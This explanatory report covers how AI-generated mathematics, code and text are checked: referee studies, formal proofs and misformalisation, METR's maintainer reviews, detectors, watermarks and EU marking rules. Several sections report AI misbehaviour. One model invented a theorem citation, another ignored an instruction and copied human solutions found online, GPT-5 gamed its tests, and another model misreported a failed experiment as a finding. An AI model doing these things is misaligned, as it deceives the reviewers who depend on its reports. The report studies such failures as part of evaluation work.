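The organisers arranged the grading of the next round themselves. In June 2026, they ran four AI systems on ten new problems and recruited 30 specialists to referee the 39 solutions (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Two or three referees judged each solution without knowing which system had written it. They counted an error as needing only minor revision if they were confident enough in another expert's ability to fix it that they wouldn't need to see the correction.

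| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The organisers counted the first two grades as passes, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. Referees often found that a solution proved the routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest step. This could easily mislead a referee who checks a sample of steps and finds them all sound.

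Some of the errors took a specialist to find. In a solution to problem 5, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical term that allows exceptions. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and the organisers thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. For problem 4, the same model cited a theorem from an earlier paper that does not contain it. The invented theorem was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove.

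The referees had no formal proofs to check their verdicts against, so their accuracy is unknown. A solution would have passed if all its referees missed the same error. Refereeing was also slow. According to Harvard FAS, Abouzaid named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the round's main findings.

By October 2026 the best systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, which combines several models, solved nine of ten new problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Thirty reviewers again graded anonymised solutions, but wrong answers now lost points, to encourage systems to give no answer when they didn't have a correct one. This improvement doesn't show whether the systems' remaining mistakes are harder to see.

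### Errors that formal proofs exposed

Formal checking has found errors that informal reading missed. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), mathematicians used Aristotle, a system made by the company Harmonic, to translate a proof drafted by ChatGPT into Lean. They noticed only afterwards that the draft was wrong, because it relied on a function that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs but didn't. This puzzled them because Lean had accepted the formal proof. They translated that proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

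AI reviewers that read ordinary prose have the same weakness as human ones. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) describes a paper that had several independent AI reviews, none of which found the gaps in two of its arguments. The gaps came to light a day after GPT-5.6 Sol began to formalise the paper. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an AI grader on 21 proofs, mostly from First Proof, that experts had classified as valid or invalid. It caught eight of the ten invalid proofs. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. When the grader had to justify every step, it caught those two as well but failed to verify three of the 11 valid proofs.

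In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers and withdrew three within a day. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) traces all three to one wrong sign. A proof checker would have rejected a step with the wrong sign.

The most famous results of that autumn came with formal versions. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 6 October the company released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version in Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest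 problems in computer science. Nobody has to decide whether these arguments sound convincing or check thousands of steps by hand.

People still had to read what the theorems state. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, also with a computer-checkable version. The two proofs establish different theorems, and only someone who understands the subject can explain why the difference matters.

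### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. If that statement doesn't match the intended theorem, a proof can pass the checker without proving the theorem, much as a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of open problems written in Lean, calls such a mismatch a misformalisation. It can arise because the translation into Lean is wrong, the original wording leaves out details, or the original author wrote something other than what they meant.

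This happened with problem 124 on a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns several different whole numbers, called bases, that are each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of the bases, using each power of each base at most once.

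In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers include d⁰, which is 1. The available numbers for this example are then

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

The sums leave no gaps if each number in the list is at most one more than the total of those before it. For any number N in the list, the powers of d below N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these totals over all the bases gives at least N − 1, the minimum needed. This proves in a few lines that the sums reach every positive whole number, which solves the problem.

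The harder version starts from d¹, so each base loses its 1 and contributes one less to the total. With three bases, the total can fall three short of what the easy proof needs, so that proof fails. The harder version also requires bases with no common factor, because otherwise every sum would be a multiple of that factor.

Lean's verdict was correct, because the statement Aristotle proved is true. But *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes that statement as weaker than the one Erdős intended, and reports that the mismatch went unnoticed until the AI found a trivial proof. The proof's simplicity revealed the mismatch, and a long, difficult proof of a slightly wrong statement would not give the same warning.

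Aristotle could get this result just by searching for a proof of the statement it was given, without deceiving anyone. Developers who reward a generator whenever Lean accepts its proof would reward proofs of the easy and hard versions equally, so training would favour mistakes in the statements that make them easier to prove.

Small slips can cause the same trouble. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* mentions a formal version of problem 480 that required m rather than n to be nonzero. According to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a missing pair of parentheses made one competition problem impossible to prove, and unnecessary assumptions made another easier than the original. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

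The problem grows with the number of proofs. The website Left to Solve invites people to use AI agents on 45,232 open problems, and press coverage in December 2026 credited it with 2,616 solutions. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) reports that thousands of proofs that passed the mechanical check still need further review, and that many have already been found to address the wrong question. Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, describes HumanLean, a tool that may help with the review by flagging mismatches in AI proofs. It found no errors in a test on nine papers, but even if it missed nothing, that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 28%.

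### Judgements left to mathematicians

Formalisation greatly reduces how much an expert has to read. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that the formal proof of one result about an Erdős problem runs to 8,513 lines. Once Lean has accepted such a proof, a mathematician can concentrate on the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. These are usually much shorter than the proof, though in some fields the definitions are long and easy to get wrong. Checking that they match the intended problem still takes expert judgement, and experts can miss a mismatch, as they did with problem 124.

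Mathematicians sometimes have to agree first on what the question is. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts how AI solved one reading of a vaguely worded problem. Members of an online forum then identified the version they thought Erdős had meant, and AI solved that too.

A checker also can't measure how new or important a result is. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof introduces a completely new construction. That assessment depends on knowing what others had tried. In First Proof's June round, solutions to problem 2 closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, down to its labels, and two of them omitted it from their references. The mathematics was correct, but the referees thought a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions immediately if a person had submitted it. In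 October, reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

Credit for the largest results is harder to settle. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies seeing that work. Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the Lean proof was checked in under 48 hours. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but has not decided who should receive it, because its rules predate AI.

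## Software maintainers, automated tests and AI-written code

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem holds in every case, but very few programs come with such a proof. Most programmers rely instead on test suites, which check a program only on chosen inputs. A program can pass all its tests and still be unfit to use, so expert reviewers also have to judge what the tests don't check.

Open-source projects publish their code, and anyone can propose a change to it, called a patch. The project's maintainers, the programmers responsible for the code, review each patch and decide whether to merge it into the project.

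### What tests leave out

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that sorts names, and the only test gives it "Cruz, Abe" and expects "Abe, Cruz". A correct function passes, but so does one that misplaces lower-case names, one that overwrites an original list that another part of the program may need, or one that uses 200 lines where five would do. Programmers can add tests for wrong results and side effects once they think of them, but a test of what a program does can't measure how easy its code is to read.

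SWE-bench Verified uses tests to score AI models on 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited their results on this benchmark, as The Decoder notes. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests on the model's patch. One set failed on the old code and checks whether the patch fixes the problem. The other passed on the old code and checks whether the patch has broken anything those tests cover.

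OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict for a different but valid solution, because programmers write them to validate one specific change. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed.

### METR's first review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though models did well on benchmarks. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR looked for an explanation by testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed all the human-written tests 38% of the time.

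The staff then manually reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. They judged none of the attempts ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4 attempts) | Failed the tests (11 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting errors | 3 | 8 |
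| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

Apart from errors in the main function, the faults were about as common in code that passed the automated tests as in code that failed them. One AI-written function, for cutting up text that contains emojis, came with 26 human-written tests and worked as the human version did. But it was longer, repeated unnecessary checks and did not use a helper function the project already had. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it, and an average of 26 minutes each for the four attempts that passed.

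In another task, the model's function returned a list where the human version returned nothing. No test covered this difference, and the instructions didn't make clear which behaviour was right.

The study is too small to give a reliable rate, since finding no acceptable patches among four is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to about 53%. The reviewers were METR's own staff, they knew that a model had written the code, and they had no human-written patches to judge by the same standard. The two projects also require more documentation and testing than most software projects do.

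### What maintainers would merge

METR (2026) fixed most of these weaknesses in a second study. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They worked on GitHub, where they normally review code. METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them to overlook any missing tests, but didn't tell them who had written each patch.

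The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. It counted patches that failed the tests as rejected. The average figures below follow from the two gaps METR reports, 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it.

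| | Passed the tests | Maintainers would merge |
|---|---|---|
| Human patches | 100% | 68% |
| AI patches | 58% | 23% |
| AI patches, relative to human patches | 58% | 34% |

Among AI patches that passed the tests, maintainers would have merged about 40%. After the adjustment, that is a little over half.

The size of the adjusted gap is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 human patches, the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points, still substantial at the lower end.

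Maintainers rejected some patches that had passed the tests because they didn't properly solve the reported problem, broke other code, or were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests had therefore missed functional faults as well as poor style. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

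GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but maintainers found GPT-5's code much weaker in quality. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes when judged by the tests and 2 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's dropped from 50 minutes to 8. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, but they show that a buyer who compares two models by test scores can miss a large difference in quality.

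It isn't clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance of AI-written code grows as models improve. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. When METR left out GPT-5, the only one of the five models that was not the best at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error.

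### Models that game their tests

Developers often train models by rewarding code that passes tests. As with a reward model, this favours anything that earns the reward. A model that earns it without doing the task is reward hacking, and METR warns that optimising for test scores may make this more common.

In METR's first study, the instructions forbade the model to look at any later version of the project's code, but in several attempts it found the human solution online. The staff excluded those attempts, then checked the others on the same tasks by hand and found a few more cases. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning revealed many cases of cheating.

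Nobody appears to have measured how often maintainers catch code that games its tests. The closest evidence is a programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which student reviewers caught about 70% of faulty programs before the model was trained on easy tests and 52% afterward.

Maintainers may struggle to catch some of this cheating. A patch copied from the human solution looks like good human work because it is. METR found the copying by examining how the model had worked, and found GPT-5's cheating in its reasoning. A maintainer who sees only the finished patch lacks both kinds of evidence, and years of experience with the project wouldn't make up for that.

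### Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with expert judgement on a wider range of work and with much newer models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task, without human help.

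Epoch graded the results against the criteria it applies to its employees' work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. They warn that the models aren't necessarily 65% of the way to that point, because the criteria the models met may have been the easier ones.

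GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A grader with experience of this work can notice such a mistake, but an automated check that the experiment had run and produced a report would have missed it.

In October the benchmark and hand-graded results broadly agreed. The two leaders were three points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and tied on the hand-graded tasks. The results diverged in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks,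 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. If the November round also gave each model a single attempt at about a dozen tasks, luck could explain part of that gap.

None of the six models in the November round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The way Epoch chooses tasks makes it more likely that no model will meet the employee standard. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and it now partly automates chart-making.

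### How far to trust the reviewers

METR's second study relied on very few maintainers. The adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, nobody can tell whether pytest's gap was larger because its code is harder for models to write well or because its reviewer was stricter.

The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches, which also shows how much these verdicts depend on the reviewer. Many of the disagreements seem to be about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. When METR used that lower bar for every patch, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so disagreement over details can't explain the gap.

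Some maintainers may have guessed which patches came from a model, or recognised human patches that their project had already merged. This could exaggerate the gap if they were harsher on AI code or more lenient on code they remembered. Some of the study's design choices helped the models instead. The maintainers ignored missing tests, a fault in all four passing attempts in METR's first study. METR also removed stray debugging files from the patches or, for the first few, told the maintainers to disregard them.

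A rejection also doesn't show that a model couldn't write an acceptable patch. Human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, but the models had only one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the code quality problems.

METR's figure of 24 points also describes older models, from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may produce much more code that maintainers would accept. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on harder tasks with checkable answers.

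The time maintainers spend on review is a harder problem to avoid. A test suite runs quickly and can be reused on every new model, but a maintainer has to review each patch. METR left three of the 18 tasks in its first study unreviewed for lack of time, and in its second it had maintainers review only half of the available human patches. Tests can reduce this work. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of those problems. The sample wasn't random, but it suggests that a project can usually discard patches that fail and have maintainers review only those that pass.

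### Training on maintainers' verdicts

It is unclear whether any AI developer has trained a model directly on maintainers' verdicts. The maintainers in METR's second study gave their verdicts after the models were released, so those models can't have learned from them. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred verdicts would also be too few to train a useful reward model. But open-source projects publish their decisions on patches, often with the reviewers' comments, so AI developers could collect far more verdicts.

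Training on those decisions would probably teach models to follow a project's conventions and write simpler code. As with other raters, it would also reward anything else that wins maintainers' approval, such as a reassuring description of the patch, so their approval would become a less reliable measure of quality.

METR also raises the possibility of having language models judge the qualities that tests can't measure and using their verdicts as rewards. In Epoch's November results, the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason for caution.

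## Watermarks, provenance records and automatic detectors

Automatic detectors, watermarks and provenance records (signed notes attached to a file) deal only with an output's origin, while test suites and proof checkers help establish whether it is correct. Detectors need no help from the generator's maker, but they rely on cues, as human judges do, and can lose accuracy when generators change. Watermarks and records work even when an output seems human, but someone has to add them, and an output can lose them later.

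### How detectors work

Developers build text detectors in two main ways. One is to train a program on labelled examples to distinguish human text from AI text. The other is to measure how predictable a text is to a language model, since machine-written text tends to use words that are likely under such a model. DetectGPT, a detector from 2023, makes many small changes to a passage and measures how they affect its probability. The changes usually make machine-written passages less probable, because the original wording was already likely, but they affect human-written passages less consistently.

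Both methods depend on the generator. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, note that trained detectors need new examples whenever a new model appears. Detectors based on predictability work best with access to the model that wrote the text, which outsiders often lack. Commercial detectors also look for familiar habits of AI prose. Anthropic, in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), cites "this isn't X, it's Y" and overuse of "quietly", which are much like the cues Russell's judges wrote down.

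Detectors share many of the weaknesses of human judges. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) point out that detectors do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of material and may wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. Accuracy also varies widely between detectors. Pangram is rarely wrong about ordinary AI-written texts, but the X-ray detector built by Shahriyar and colleagues wrongly flagged most of the real images in an unfamiliar collection.

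### A limit on every judge of the finished text

However good a detector is, its accuracy depends on how much AI outputs differ from human ones. The total variation distance, TV, measures this difference. If P_A(x) is the probability that an AI system produces text x, and P_H(x) is the probability that a person does, then

TV = ½ Σ |P_A(x) − P_H(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if people and machines produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

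Suppose there were only three kinds of text. People write plain text 50% of the time, polished text 30% and eccentric text 20%. The machine's shares are 40%, 50% and 10%. The differences are 10, 20 and 10 points, so the total variation distance (TV) is half their sum, or 0.2. A judge does best by answering "AI" only for polished text, the one kind that the machine produces more often than people do. This gives a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 30%. The gap of 20 points equals TV, and no other rule gives a larger one.

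The same holds in general. The hit rate can never exceed the false alarm rate by more than TV. AUROC is the average hit rate across all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, and Sadasivan and colleagues used this to show that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the corresponding limit on errors. If half of the texts are AI-written, even the best possible judge misjudges a fraction ½(1 − TV) of them.

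| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Lowest possible share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 5% |

Accusing someone of cheating requires a very low false alarm rate, which makes the limit on detection stricter. A judge can catch 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is at least 0.89.

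The limit applies to experts as well as programs, because the proof assumes nothing about how the judge reaches a verdict. If a person and a machine write the same paragraph, an experienced editor can't tell the two copies apart any better than a detector can. To do better, the editor needs evidence from outside the text, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the author.

Results from real judges also show how large TV must be. Russell's panel was almost never wrong, so TV for articles like the ones it judged was probably close to 1. The inexperienced readers who did little better than guessing had missed evidence that was there, so their failure didn't show that the articles were undetectable.

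Sadasivan and colleagues expect the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text to shrink as models improve. They estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and found that it fell as the model grew. There are too many possible texts to measure TV directly, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups, which discards almost everything a reader would notice. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate existing text, whereas developers also train today's chatbots to win approval, which can make their writing less like ordinary human prose.

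A stronger reason for concern is that people can deliberately reduce TV by training a model to imitate a particular group of writers. Pangram almost never flagged the excerpts from models fine-tuned on one novelist's books, possibly for this reason. However, a detector's failure doesn't prove that the evidence is gone, because a better detector might still find it.

### More samples from one source

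Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is too pessimistic when a judge has many samples from the same source. A platform that suspects an account of being a bot, for example, can look at hundreds of its posts. Each post may reveal very little, but the evidence accumulates. For n independent samples, TV approaches 1 roughly as

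TV(n) ≈ 1 − e^(−nC)

where C, the Chernoff information, measures how easily the two sources can be told apart.

Suppose 55% of an AI system's posts contain an emoji, compared with 45% of people's posts, and nothing else separates them. TV for one post is 0.1. A judge who counts the posts with emojis and answers "AI" if they are in the majority would make these errors, again assuming that half of the accounts are AI:

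| Posts examined | Accounts misjudged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 25 | 31% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 400 | 2% |

The number of posts the judge needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text. If a new generator halves that distance, the judge needs about four times as many posts.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that TV in the formula, which they don't dispute, should describe all the evidence the judge has. Their reply helps platforms more than teachers, who may have only one essay to judge. Each sentence in a long essay can add evidence, but *Who Wrote This?* notes that the limit alone does not guarantee that errors will approach zero as a text gets longer. Later sentences may repeat the evidence in earlier ones. An account that mixes human and AI posts also breaks the assumption that every sample comes from one source.

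### How SynthID marks text

A watermark avoids the limit by deliberately making AI outputs differ from human ones. Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the text version of SynthID, Google's watermarking technology.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a random draw then picks one. SynthID-Text changes only the draw, which it replaces with a knockout tournament:

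1. A program combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. For each round of the tournament, the seed fixes a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The model draws candidates according to its usual probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.

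Take a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model draws "grey" four times, "overcast" twice, and "wet" and "windy" once each, with these invented scores:

| Word | Times drawn | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| overcast | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If each "grey" meets one of the other words in round 1, every "grey" loses. In round 2, "wet" beats one "overcast", while the other "overcast" ties with "windy" and advances by chance. In the final, "overcast" beats "wet" and becomes the next word.

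When the preceding words are different, the scores change and "grey" may win. As long as each match has two competitors, each word comes up exactly as often, on average over all seeds, as it would without the watermark, so a reader without the key has no new cue to learn.

Someone with the key can recalculate the scores of every word in a finished text and average them without the model. The word "overcast", for example, contributes scores of 1, 0 and 1. The average should be about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text, because the watermarking process tends to select high-scoring words.

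Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds, so a text of 200 tokens gives 6,000 scores. If these behave like coin tosses, the average score of an unmarked text will fall between about 0.487 and 0.513 in 95% of cases. With 20 tokens, the range widens to about 0.46 to 0.54, so a weak watermark is much harder to detect.

Watermarking is less prone to false alarms than detectors are. An author who doesn't know the key can't favour high-scoring words, whatever their style, so formal or non-native English should not raise suspicion. The check also still works when a new model writes quite differently from the old one, provided its maker keeps adding the watermark.

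The watermark seems to have little effect on quality. Google sent a random share of Gemini users' questions to a watermarked version of the model and analysed about 20 million responses from the marked and unmarked versions. Thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. Such ratings can miss real faults, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery, but people who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side also had no significant preference.

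### What a watermark misses

A text watermark works only where the model can choose between words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right, so there are no alternatives to choose between. Anthropic says its watermark, a version of SynthID-Text, is therefore weaker in factual passages and in code. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can also narrow their choices. Ordinary improvements to a generator could therefore weaken its watermark, even if nobody intends to hide anything.

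Editing weakens the mark too. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of it in place and a complete rewrite to remove it, but its explanation gives no error rates. In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues found that repeated automatic rewording cut detection of an older watermark from nearly every passage to about one in ten. Raters thought about 70% of the reworded passages preserved the content well. These results do not show how SynthID would perform today, though Google's researchers also acknowledge that rewording weakens it.

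A positive result can also be forged. Sadasivan's team showed that someone could learn enough about a watermark to make human-written text carry it, so the text could be falsely attributed to a company's model. Dathathri and colleagues list such forgery among the unsolved problems of watermarking.

Even a genuine mark shows only that the generator helped to produce the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their drafts could produce marked documents. Anthropic says that proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected, but that a translation carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A university that treated the mark as proof of cheating could therefore punish a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it.

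### Signed records

C2PA is an open standard for provenance records, which its users call content credentials. According to Anthropic, camera makers and photo-editing software use it, and Claude attaches such a record to supported image files. The process has four steps:

1. The camera, editing program or generator writes a statement about how it made or changed the file.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents.
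3. It signs the statement and the hash with a private cryptographic key and stores the result in the file's metadata, the information that accompanies the picture or sound.
4. A program that checks the record uses a matching public key to verify the signature, then recalculates the hash. If someone has altered the picture without updating the record, the two codes no longer match.

Checking the signature on a provenance record doesn't require choosing a threshold, as reading a watermark does. Anyone with suitable software can do it, because the verification key can be made public without letting others forge signatures. The verdict still depends on trusting the signer. A valid signature from a camera shows that the camera recorded the picture, but not that the scene was what it appeared to be.

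The main weakness of provenance records is that they are separate from the content they describe. A program that converts or resaves a picture may drop the metadata without changing how the picture looks. Text copied from a chat window has no file to carry a record, which is one reason companies use watermarks for text.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

An output without a watermark or record may be a person's work, may come from a generator that adds no mark, or may have lost its mark. Dathathri and colleagues note that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models, which anyone can run on their own computers. Each company's watermark also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from Gemini.

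Suppose half of 1,000 articles are AI-written, 60% of those come from generators that add a mark, and 80% of the marks survive. A check for marks finds 240 of the 500 AI articles. Of the 760 articles without a surviving mark, 260 (34%) are AI-written. This share could be higher where people have a reason to hide their use of AI, because they can choose a generator that adds no mark.

Checking a text for every company's watermark also increases the risk of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each have a false alarm rate of 1% and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human-written text is 18%. An organisation that combines many watermark checks needs a much stricter threshold for each one.

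A missing record can be informative where everyone agrees to sign genuine items. If a hospital's scanners signed every X-ray, as Tordjman's team recommends, an unsigned image would deserve a closer look. Hospital staff want genuine images to keep their signatures, while someone passing off an AI image as real would want its watermark removed. But no such agreement covers photographs and articles online.

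### The European marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the deadline for systems already on the market as 2 December, which has now passed. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

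The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content exempts systems that only assist with editing and don't substantially change the input, and systems authorised by law to detect or prevent crime, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). It also reports that common technical standards are still being written. The law firm Cobalt says content already in circulation before 2 August needs no mark. Enforcement is only beginning, and Poland's office, which 凤凰网 calls the first national AI enforcement body in the EU to be fully set up, began work on 28 October.

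The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a recognised way to comply with the law. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that, according to the code, no single technique meets all four legal requirements, so providers should use at least two layers of marking for most content. If one layer fails, the other may survive.

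IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, identifies the two layers as signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC considers C2PA the only technology that meets the metadata requirements, though the code doesn't name it. Companies can also keep a log or fingerprint of what their systems produce and search it for matches. Logs don't depend on a mark surviving, but Dathathri and colleagues note that storing every conversation raises privacy concerns.

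In an interview summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. The drafters discussed a threshold with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The tweets that Dawkins and colleagues studied would fall far below it.

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Signing is a commitment, so these figures don't measure how much content already carries a mark.

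Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 or earlier. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google has worked with to promote trust across platforms. Anthropic marks text from Claude models launched since 2 August and is extending this to older models. It marks text worldwide because it has no reliable way to limit the mark to Europe.

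People outside these companies can't yet check everything easily. The code commits signatories to offering free detection, but Anthropic has limited its text detector to a group that includes selected businesses, and takes requests for access. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to try each company's tool separately. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detection systems or add a public signpost showing which tool to use.

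### Origin without quality or truth

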